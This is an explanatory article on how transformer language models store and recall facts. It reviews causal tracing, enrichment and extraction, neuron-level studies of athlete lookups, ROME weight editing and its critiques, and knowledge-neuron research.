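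To find out what the subject's vector contains by then, the researchers took its 50 highest-scoring tokens under the logit lens and measured the share that matched uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. They called this share the attributes rate. At the last subject token, it rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. In GPT-2 XL, before any layer had processed the subject, the rate averaged only 19.3% even for the subject's best-scoring token vector, and 4.1% for the mean of its token vectors.

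Geva and colleagues removed updates to the last subject token, ten layers at a time, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the early MLP updates reduced the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. This is the evidence for enrichment, and it points to somewhat lower layers than Meng and colleagues' localisation hypothesis does. However, Meng and colleagues measured the probability of one answer, while Geva and colleagues counted words connected with the subject, many of which the prompt did not ask for.

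The study also counts a word as an attribute whether or not it is true of the subject. In one example, the words ranked highly for the vector of Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Enrichment, as the study measures it, therefore adds associations, some of which would be false answers to an ordinary question about the subject.

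The answer is usually not at the top of such a list. When attention later extracted the answer, its average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top token of an attention block's output at the last position matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs at the same position. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%.

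Extraction depends on enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when the researchers made attention read the subject's vectors from earlier layers. But attention heads also encode some mappings from subject to answer in their own weights. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head were enough to map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and heads that often took part in extraction encoded hundreds of them. The calculation is approximate because it applies the head to the tokens' starting vectors, while in a real run the head reads enriched vectors. Even so, the result makes it hard to maintain that MLPs supply the facts and attention only moves them.

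The three-step account does not explain every correct answer. In nearly a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts, no attention block ranked the answer first, so the model must have produced those answers in some other way, perhaps through several blocks that each raised the right token's score a little.

### Several contributions to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found evidence that answers do build up in this way. They mainly studied the open model Pythia 2.8B, at the last position of prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their method, direct logit attribution, relies on the final vector being a sum of block outputs. Apart from a rescaling step, each block's output contributes separately to each token's logit, so the researchers could calculate each contribution. An attention head's output is also a weighted sum over the positions it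 reads, so they could work out how much of its contribution came from the subject and the relation respectively.

They describe four sources of the answer:

- Subject heads read the subject and raise its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum.
- Relation heads read the relation and raise many answers of the right type, such as "Italy" and "Spain" for a question about a country.
- Mixed heads read both.
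- MLPs at the last position raise many answers that fit the relation.

To see why adding these contributions works, suppose the subject adds 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", the relation adds 3 to those of "Italy" and "Spain", and we ignore all other tokens.

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 | 91% |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5% |
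| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4.5% |

The subject's contribution alone would give "Italy" and "Rome" 49% each. Only "Italy" gets support from both sources, so neither source has to single out the right answer on its own.

Subject heads add a subject's attributes regardless of which relation is in the prompt. For example, one subject head still noticeably raises the model's score for "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. Relation heads depend little on the subject. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from prompts about other subjects, average performance did not fall. They also found preliminary signs that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

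This arrangement could lead a model to give the wrong attribute of the right person. For example, a subject head that raised the score of "Chicago" for Barack Obama could do so whether the question was about where he taught law or where he was born. To answer the birthplace question correctly, the model would need other contributions that favoured "Honolulu" strongly enough to outweigh "Chicago". The study did not test this example. Like the earlier studies, it kept only prompts that the model could answer, which here meant that the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring.

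The additive account also changes what we can infer from where a block acts. MLPs at the last subject token may supply "Italy" as an attribute of the Colosseum, while MLPs at the last position raise the scores of country names in general. Both affect the answer, but only the MLPs at the subject token need information about the Colosseum.

### A working lookup that nobody could read

The most detailed study of MLPs at the subject is *Fact Finding*, a series of posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind. The team tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. To limit lucky guesses, they used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They note that if a model guessed at random among three sports for 1,000 athletes it did not know, about 333 would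 pass a test that required only the right answer. The filter that Meng and colleagues describe has no minimum confidence.

Because one attention head in layer 16 did much of the extraction, the team replaced everything from layer 16 upwards with a fixed linear map calculated from that head's weights and the unembedding. This simplified model still gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. When they applied the same map to vectors from lower layers, it already gave the right sport about 90% of the time at layer 6. It worked almost as well when the input contained only the athlete's name, which suggests that the model retrieves the sport whenever it processes the name, even if nothing in the text has called for it yet.

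The Google DeepMind team also found that, from layer 2 upwards, replacing the attention outputs at the name with their average values did little harm. Attention in layers 0 and 1 mainly combined the tokens of the name. For athletes with two-token names, the team could reduce this step to adding one vector for the first name and one for the surname. A stack of five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6, then turned this sum into a vector from which a linear map could read the sport. The team reported that this simplified model was right for 86% of the athletes.

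This is stronger evidence for storage in MLPs than causal tracing provides. The vector that enters the stack predicts the sport poorly, the vector that leaves it predicts the sport well, and only the five MLPs lie between them. Their weights must therefore contribute most of the information that links these names to these sports. However, the finding covers only one relation with three possible answers, and the layers are near the bottom of the model, below what most descriptions would call the middle.

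The team could not work out how the five MLPs do it. Their simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons each detect a combination of names. A neuron that computes

ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, is active only when both are present. Such a neuron could then output everything the model knows about Michael Jordan. The hypothesis implies that the MLPs work in parallel, since each neuron goes directly from the name to its attributes, and that the same neurons matter for every fact about one person.

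Neither held up. Cutting the connections between the MLPs, especially those leaving layer 2, made the model perform much worse, so later layers use what earlier ones compute. The team caution that this could also happen if layer 2 only rescaled the names in a fixed way that later layers expect. They also disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Jordan. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics, possibly because both answers are years.

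To measure directly whether a neuron combines the two names, they compared its activation on four kinds of name:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(other first name, other surname)

where E is the average activation. If the neuron simply adds up the evidence from the two names, the excess is zero. If it responds only to the combination, the excess is positive. Many of the neurons that directly affected the answer did have a positive excess, but most of it was already present in their input. The neuron's own nonlinear step accounted for a median of about 23%. Earlier MLPs had evidently done much of the combining.

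The other hypothesis starts from a problem with adding name vectors. Suppose a neuron reads the sum directly and we want it to fire for two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Its input for a name is a score for the first name plus a score for the surname, so

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If both scores on the left exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the neuron also fires for a name that may not belong to anyone. The team proposed that the first few MLPs avoid this by scrambling each full name into a nearly unique vector, like a hash function, and that later MLPs look up the scrambled vectors.

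The strict form of this hypothesis was also wrong. If the vector were purely scrambled, probes could not detect the sport until the lookup began, but they improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Scrambling should also affect known and unknown names alike, yet the MLP outputs were larger for known ones. The MLPs did, however, remove about 60% to 70% of the additive structure from their outputs. The team think a looser version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, may be partly true, but they could not find a way to test it decisively.

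One neuron in layer 5 was easier to describe. It was more active for baseball players than for others, with an AUROC of 0.89, and fixing it at its average value raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", so it was not specific to baseball. The team think they mostly failed at their more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering the lookup.

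Their results may also count against the conjecture that the MLPs in the critical range are interchangeable. If later MLPs need the outputs of earlier ones, as they seem to for athletes' sports, the arrangement of the layers matters. A fact inserted from outside might still work in any of several layers, which editing experiments could test.

More recent work gives some reason to expect progress with neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares MLP neurons with the features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break activations down into more interpretable parts. It reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as those features, and uses this to trace circuits through individual neurons. A short list of the neurons behind an answer would narrow the search but would not by itself explain how a stack of MLPs maps one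 name to basketball and another to baseball.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from the GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and smaller models that DeepSeek trained from Llama and Qwen. For each model, it used 100 prompts that the model answered correctly.

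In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect, as in the original work. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models derived from them, early attention also had a large effect, and the researchers describe it as more important than the MLPs in the smaller of these models. The researchers then kept the restored state but set either the attention or the MLP outputs back to their corrupted values in the layers where the effects were most concentrated. If a block matters, this should remove much of the effect of restoring the state.

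| Model | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, MLPs matter more than attention in all four models, including the two where restoring attention had seemed very effective. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates attention, because information blocked in one attention layer can reach its destination by another route. They therefore set block outputs at the last subject token to zero, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words associated with the subject. In this test, early attention mattered a great deal in Qwen, and they conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their factual associations there.

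The results do not divide neatly by model family. Llama 3.2 3B also lost many subject-related words when the researchers removed early attention, and GPT-2 Large showed a strong attention effect in the restoration test. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model derived from Qwen gave inconsistent results.

Another possible explanation for the Qwen result is that removing early attention kept the model from assembling the subject's name. The last subject token can only receive the rest of the name through attention. In Pythia 2.8B, attention in the first two layers combined the name's tokens, and later MLPs looked up the facts. If Qwen works similarly, then without early attention its MLPs would process "Needle" without "Space", and recall would fail even if every link to Seattle were in the MLP weights. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would have to let attention assemble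 the name and remove only its other contributions, as the Google DeepMind team did for athletes.

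## What editing a layer's weights shows about where facts are held

Causal tracing and attention knockout change activations, not weights. If a model stores facts in its weights, a more direct test is to edit some of them and see whether the answers change to match. Meng and colleagues did this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which can make GPT-2 XL output that the Space Needle is in Paris by changing one matrix in one MLP. They took their results to confirm that middle-layer MLPs play an important role in storing facts. Later work found that edits also succeed in layers that probably did not store the fact.

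### How ROME inserts a fact

ROME treats W_proj, the second matrix of an MLP, as a linear associative memory. It links the Space Needle to Paris in three steps.

1. **Compute the subject's key.** The model reads 50 short texts that it generated itself, each followed by "Space Needle". ROME averages the neuron activations at the last subject token, and this average is the key k.
2. **Optimise a value.** ROME searches for a vector v that makes the model predict "Paris" when v replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. No weights change in this step.
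3. **Insert the pair.** ROME replaces W_proj, written W here, with a new matrix:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C = KKᵀ summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one. Multiplying W' by the subject's key shows that the edit works:

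W'k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v

For any other key q, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. The factor C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many keys share, which minimizes the total squared change across the layer's usual keys.

The earlier two-key example shows both effects. The memory stored the key (1, 0) with the value Seattle = (1, 0), and the key (0, 1) with the value Paris = (0, 1), so W and C were both the identity matrix. To change the first key's value to Paris, we set k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), which gives Λ = (−1, 1). The new matrix W' has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

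| Query | Answer before the edit | Output after the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), stored | Seattle, over 99.9% | (0, 1) | Paris, over 99.9% |
| (0, 1), stored | Paris, over 99.9% | (0, 1) | Paris, over 99.9% |
| (0.8, 0.6), not stored | Seattle, 88% | (0, 1.4) | Paris, over 99.9% |

The edit doesn't change the output for the other stored key because the two keys are orthogonal. The unstored key (0.8, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.8 with the edited key, so its output receives 0.8 of the change, which is enough to switch the answer from Seattle to Paris.

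### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on two benchmarks. Each record in the first, zsRE, contains a fact to insert, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. Scores are the percentage of correct answers after the edit. The researchers created the second, CounterFact, as a harder test. It contains 21,919 false statements that the models initially scored lower than the true ones.

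An edit on CounterFact counts as effective if it makes the new object more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same criterion to reworded prompts. Specificity measures whether the old object is still more probable than the new one for similar subjects where the old object is correct. For example, if an edit changes a landmark's location from Seattle to another city, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

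| Benchmark and model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL before editing | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL with ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL with ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| CounterFact, GPT-J before editing | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| CounterFact, GPT-J with ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

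On zsRE, specificity is low even before editing because the model often gets the unrelated fact wrong. Meng and colleagues say this score is a poor measure of damage, since an edit is most likely to affect related subjects. CounterFact tests related subjects, and ROME lowered specificity there by only three or four points. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer in GPT-2 XL reached 87.9 on paraphrases, but its specificity fell to 40.4. Limiting the size of the weight changes during fine-tuning kept specificity at 70.3, but the paraphrase score was only 48.7.

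CounterFact's scoring is lenient in one respect, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one, not the model's top answer. In GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 points on paraphrases, so the edits carried over to other wordings with some loss.

In one example, the researchers inserted the false statement that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. The edited model described him as a physician in text that did not repeat the inserted sentence. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, an error it had also made before the edit. Specificity here means that the edit leaves other answers unchanged, whether they are right or wrong.

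Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and those at layer 18, near the centre of the band they had found with causal tracing, carried over best to paraphrases. When they edited attention in the late layers instead, the model could repeat the new statement but did not apply it to other wordings. They describe this on their project page as the difference between knowing a fact and merely saying it.

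### From a successful edit to a location

The argument from editing to storage has three steps:

1. Changing the weights of this layer changes the model's answer about a fact.
2. An edit can change a fact only in a layer that holds it.
3. So this layer held the fact.

Meng and colleagues present the tests at different layers as a way to confirm that the MLPs picked out by tracing store the associations, though they do not set out the argument in these two steps. Their scores support the first step well. The conclusion also needs the second step, and the formula for the edit gives a reason to doubt that step, because W'k = v holds whatever W contained beforehand.

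Suppose W is a matrix of zeros, so the memory is empty. With k = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and C equal to the identity, the edited matrix returns Paris for the first key, just as it did when the memory already held Seattle. The same kind of edit could give Brenda Johnston a birthplace, even though the model has no earlier fact about her to replace.

The formula guarantees only what the layer outputs. The model's other weights determine whether that output leads to "Paris". But ROME searches for a v that has this effect, so a successful edit shows that such a vector exists and that later layers can use it.

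*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment that used the MLP unit with the smallest activation across a body of text to link two randomly chosen frequent tokens. Where the first token appeared, the second rose from rank 578 to rank 1 in the model's predictions. Elsewhere its rank barely moved, from 778 to 782, and the model's error on held-out text rose by 0.25%. A link between two tokens is simpler than a fact with a subject, relation and object, but the unit had been nearly inactive and the model had shown no sign of making this link, so the edit created the association rather than revealing one already there.

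ROME can replace a fact without erasing the original association, because the layers' contributions add up. If the other layers together add 3 to the logit of "Seattle" and the edited layer adds 6 to that of "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" with the original association still in its weights. So even if replacing a fact is harder than adding a link where there was none, it isn't because the old association has to be erased.

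### Comparing edits with traces, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only as averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them for each fact separately. They traced 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly, restoring the MLP outputs of five layers at a time. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. If tracing finds where a fact is and edits work best there, the facts with the strongest tracing effect at a layer should be the easiest to edit at that layer.

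They measured the success of an edit by its rewrite score, the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises "Paris" from 2% to 51% therefore scores 0.5.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was close to zero in most layers, and −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT do not usually edit, such as layers 16 to 20, yet both methods worked well.

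The 94.7% figure needs care because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation probably comes from the contrast between that layer and the rest. Scores so near the maximum also left little variation for tracing to predict. But if edits succeed at almost every layer, success at one layer is weak evidence of where the fact was held. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship between tracing and editing results when they measured paraphrase and specificity scores, used GPT-2 XL, or switched to the zsRE dataset.

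They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the original task was to make the model answer "Sweden". In three variants, they tried to make "Spain" less probable, to make it more probable, or to produce the answer the model gives when noise obscures the subject. The fourth, Fact Forcing, is the most like tracing. It adds noise to the subject and edits the weights so that the model answers "Spain" anyway.

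Fact Forcing, with fine-tuning as the editing method, showed the strongest positive relationship, but tracing still explained only about 3% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained. In practice, always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using each fact's trace to choose the layer.

If edits worked only where a fact is held, then edits that work at nearly every layer would mean that nearly every layer holds the fact, and little would be left of the claim about middle layers. One could keep the premise by denying that tracing finds the right place, since a block can pass on information it does not store, but that would not rescue the claim.

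The relationship between tracing effects and editing success also varies between models when researchers compare averages. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, and edits worked well across a much wider range of layers than those with strong tracing effects. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several studies in which edits to MLPs or attention in deeper layers worked better than edits to early MLPs. Late attention may therefore be a better place to edit than Meng and colleagues' experiment suggested, at least with other methods.

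The same problem arises beyond facts and MLPs. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied attempts to make the language model Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully by changing the outputs of its attention heads. Earlier work had used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 heads. With a standard method for calculating the changes, editing those 16 worked much better than editing 16 random ones, which looked like good evidence that the selected heads had a special role in truthfulness.

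Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible change for each set of heads. The selected heads now did about as well as training across all the heads, but so did many random sets. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five were each as effective alone, and none of the five had scored well on the probes. The earlier difference seems to have come from a poor way of calculating the changes.

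These experiments concern truthfulness, so they do not show where facts are stored. But ROME also uses optimisation to find a value that produces the desired answer. The resulting edit may depend more on what later layers can respond to than on what the edited layer contained.

### How an edit can work in a layer that lacks the fact

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen inside an MLP. They start with a form of activation patching that replaces only part of an activation. Let u_A be the neuron activations for the Eiffel Tower, u_B those for the Colosseum, and e a vector of length 1 that gives a direction. Patching from the Colosseum into the Eiffel Tower along e gives

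u_patched = u_A + (e·u_B − e·u_A)e

The patch replaces the activation's component along the direction e with the one from the Colosseum run and leaves the rest unchanged. If the answer changed from "Paris" to "Rome", that would suggest, but not establish, that e represents the monument's location.

A small example with invented numbers shows why that can be wrong. Suppose an MLP has two neurons, with activations (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (3, 0) for the Colosseum. W_proj is the single row (0, 1), so its output depends only on the second neuron, and a higher output favours "Rome". The first neuron's activation differs between the monuments but has no effect on the answer, and Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The second neuron could affect the answer, but its activation is the same for both monuments, so they call its direction dormant. Let e point halfway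 between these two directions, so that e = (1, 1)/√2.

| Change to the Eiffel Tower run | Neuron activations | Push towards "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Replace both neurons with their Colosseum values | (3, 0) | 0 |
| Patch along e | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Change W_proj from (0, 1) to (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The patch uses a difference in the first neuron to activate the second, which neither monument activates by itself. The last row shows a rank-one edit with the same effect. Before the edit, the MLP contributed nothing about either monument's location. The edit changes the answer just by making W_proj's output depend on a neuron that previously had no effect on it.

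Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. They used optimisation to find directions along which a patch switched the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They also proved that any such patch has a corresponding rank-one edit that gives the same MLP output at that token. In their tests, these edits changed the model's predictions in nearly the same way as the patches did. They offer this as an explanation for Hase and colleagues' results, because such an edit can work even if the fact is not in the weights it changes.

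In a separate task, in which GPT-2 has to name the right person in a sentence, researchers found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which cannot hold anything the model learned.

Replacing one whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, but the layer may still hold a small share of the information about the subject. Single MLPs rarely had much effect in causal tracing either. A small contribution cannot explain the large effect of the edit, which must come mostly from what the edit adds.

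Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for these cases and regard the effects as facts about the geometry of a model's representations. When they apply the test of removing the disconnected part to a toy network that Makelov and colleagues designed, a direction that both sides accept as genuine loses 80% of its effect, so the test can reject good explanations. They also point out that patches in the MLP switched the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases in the task with names, which they consider weak evidence.

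Their objections make it harder to tell whether the model really uses a particular direction, but they do not show that a layer must hold a fact before someone can edit it there. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) distinguishes the success of an intervention at a site from the effect of patching the whole site. In the task with names, patching along the disputed MLP direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. This mismatch alone does not show that a direction is spurious, because directions that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine can also have a larger effect than patching the whole site.

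### What a successful edit does show

If the middle MLPs are interchangeable, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, edits should work in several of them. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. On this view, an edit can succeed in one layer even if the fact is stored in another.

This defence preserves the conjecture, but it means that a successful edit no longer shows where the fact was originally stored. If any of several layers could hold the Space Needle's city, inserting "Paris" into one of them doesn't show which one held "Seattle". The conjecture also covers only the middle layers, while ROME achieved high rewrite scores in GPT-J from layer 1 to layer 25.

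The evidence that layers are interchangeable is also limited. The experiment behind Meng and colleagues' conjecture swapped adjacent layers, while Hase and colleagues cite work showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both results can hold if only neighbouring layers do similar work. Even neighbours may depend on each other, as Google DeepMind's study of athletes suggested. Inserting a fact with ROME avoids much of this difficulty, because ROME fits the new value to the later layers.

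The edits show that a middle-layer MLP can carry an association between a subject and an object. ROME's paraphrase scores also show that the vector at the last subject token contains enough information to identify the subject, and that later layers use what the MLP adds there when the question is reworded. These results fit the account of enrichment and extraction, and they make storage in these layers possible, but evidence that the model originally stored a fact there has to come from elsewhere, such as the athlete study.

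### Edits that depend on the name

The benchmark scores can also overstate what an edit changes. One researcher tested ROME informally in 2022, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were there, but only when the prompt named the tower. When the prompt didn't, the model wrote about the Colosseum, as it might have without the edit. Prompts about Paris could still lead the model to mention the Eiffel Tower.

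In another test, an edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model gave English when the prompt named her, but still gave French when the prompt identified her through one of her films. Meng and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation, noting that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

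The researcher also tested whether an edit to one word affects related words, by making the model say that cheese comes from cow dung instead of milk. The edit had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it did affect the answer for some individual cheeses such as cheddar, feta and gouda, though not consistently. In a comparison of several such words, editing one lowered the probability of "milk" for all of them to some degree. Editing "cheddar" affected the prediction for "cheese" more than the prediction for "cheddar".

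The rank-one formula suggests why this happens. An edit changes the output for another word in proportion to (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, which depends on how similar the two words' keys are in that layer rather than directly on what the words mean. The keys for "cheese" and "cheddar" may overlap enough for the change to spread, as with the query (0.8, 0.6) in the example, while the key for "fromage" may not. If the edit had changed a single stored fact about cheese, we would expect the output for "fromage" to change too, and the output for "gouda" to change only if the model treated gouda as cheese in general.

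These were informal tests of a few examples, and the results varied with the wording of the prompts. However, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* describes a broader problem of superficial editing, in which a method changes the model's outputs without giving it knowledge it can use in further reasoning. A method can have this problem and still get a very high efficacy score. It therefore seems safer to say that ROME inserts an association from a name to an object than that it inserts a fact.

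### Inserted falsehoods and hallucinations

ROME works the same way for true and false statements. The key comes from the last subject token, the edited MLP adds a value, and later layers use that value to answer. The CounterFact benchmark consists of false statements, such as the Space Needle being in Paris. Nothing in the formula marks the new value as false, and later layers respond to it much as they would to a correct association. A false association in the weights is therefore enough to produce a false answer, without a separate mechanism for making things up.

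An inserted association can also cause an error about a different subject. In a separate test of ROME, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome", although the edit was only meant to change the Louvre's location. Later layers may have taken the new value from the Louvre's vector and used it to complete the sentence about Obama.

Hallucinations in an unedited model may not arise this way. ROME optimises its value until the new answer becomes the most probable, usually by a wide margin. A model's own errors may come from much weaker signals, or from several contributions that add up to the wrong answer. An edit may also make the MLP use neurons that it had not used before, so the step inside the edited layer may not resemble ordinary recall, even if the later steps do.

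Edits are also a better model for associated hallucinations, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, than for guesses, such as "Portland" for Brenda Johnston's. ROME could link her name to a city, but the answer would then depend on her name in a way the original guess did not.

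## Recalled facts, word patterns and guesses

A model can give a right answer without having learned the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names usually come from Sweden. The researchers who ran the tracing and attention experiments above used prompts that the model answered correctly, and they generally took the answers to be recalled facts.

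### Knowledge neurons

A very specific version of the storage claim is that each fact is stored in a handful of neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for these "knowledge neurons" in BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. A typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is ____".

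Their method, integrated gradients, raises one neuron's activation from 0 to its normal value w and adds up how the probability P of the right answer responds:

score = w ∫ P′(αw) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's activation. Since the formula varies only one neuron, the integral equals P(w) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability falls when that neuron is switched off. If switching it off lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 60% to 45%, the neuron's score is 0.15.

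For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth as high as the top neuron. To filter out neurons that respond to incidental vocabulary or grammar, they then compared different wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that most wordings shared, starting with a threshold of 70%. They adjusted this threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact lay between two and five, and ended up with 4.13. The number is small partly because they tuned the threshold this way, so it does not show that a fact needs only four neurons.

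Setting these neurons to 0 lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Suppressing neurons chosen for their high activation lowered it by only 1.5%. Some effect is unsurprising, because the search selects neurons whose removal makes the right answer less likely. The differences between facts are more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared 0.09. The neurons for Ireland and Dublin were also much more active for sentences that describe Dublin as the capital than for one that describes it as an iconic destination.

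That sensitivity to the relation makes sense because the researchers examined neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer. Most of the neurons they identified were in the top layers. The results therefore provide little evidence about middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, which in a left-to-right model cannot respond to a relation that comes later.

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether different wordings of a fact share neurons. They scored each fact by the share of its neurons that were found for more than one wording, and classed facts below a cut-off as inconsistent. In Llama 3 8B, three search methods agreed that 77% of facts were inconsistent. That figure depends on the cut-off, but even the facts above it had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19. Erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact had almost no effect on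 the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings had more effect on the fact, but it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 105%. Chen and colleagues conclude that such neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact.

### A plural neuron and a singular neuron

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same kind of search on grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the search identified the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and never for nouns paired with "this" or "that". It identified another neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that", but never for pairs with "these" or "those". Both neurons are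 in the top layers, like most of the neurons the search finds for facts.

Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "several" and "both", which the search for the neuron had not used. Most singular words became more likely, but "scattered" became less likely, even though English allows it with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting". The probabilities of words such as "any", "all" and "unified" shifted less. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects how often words occur together as well as grammar. It may instead represent the idea of several things, since "scattered" usually goes with plural nouns because of its meaning, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

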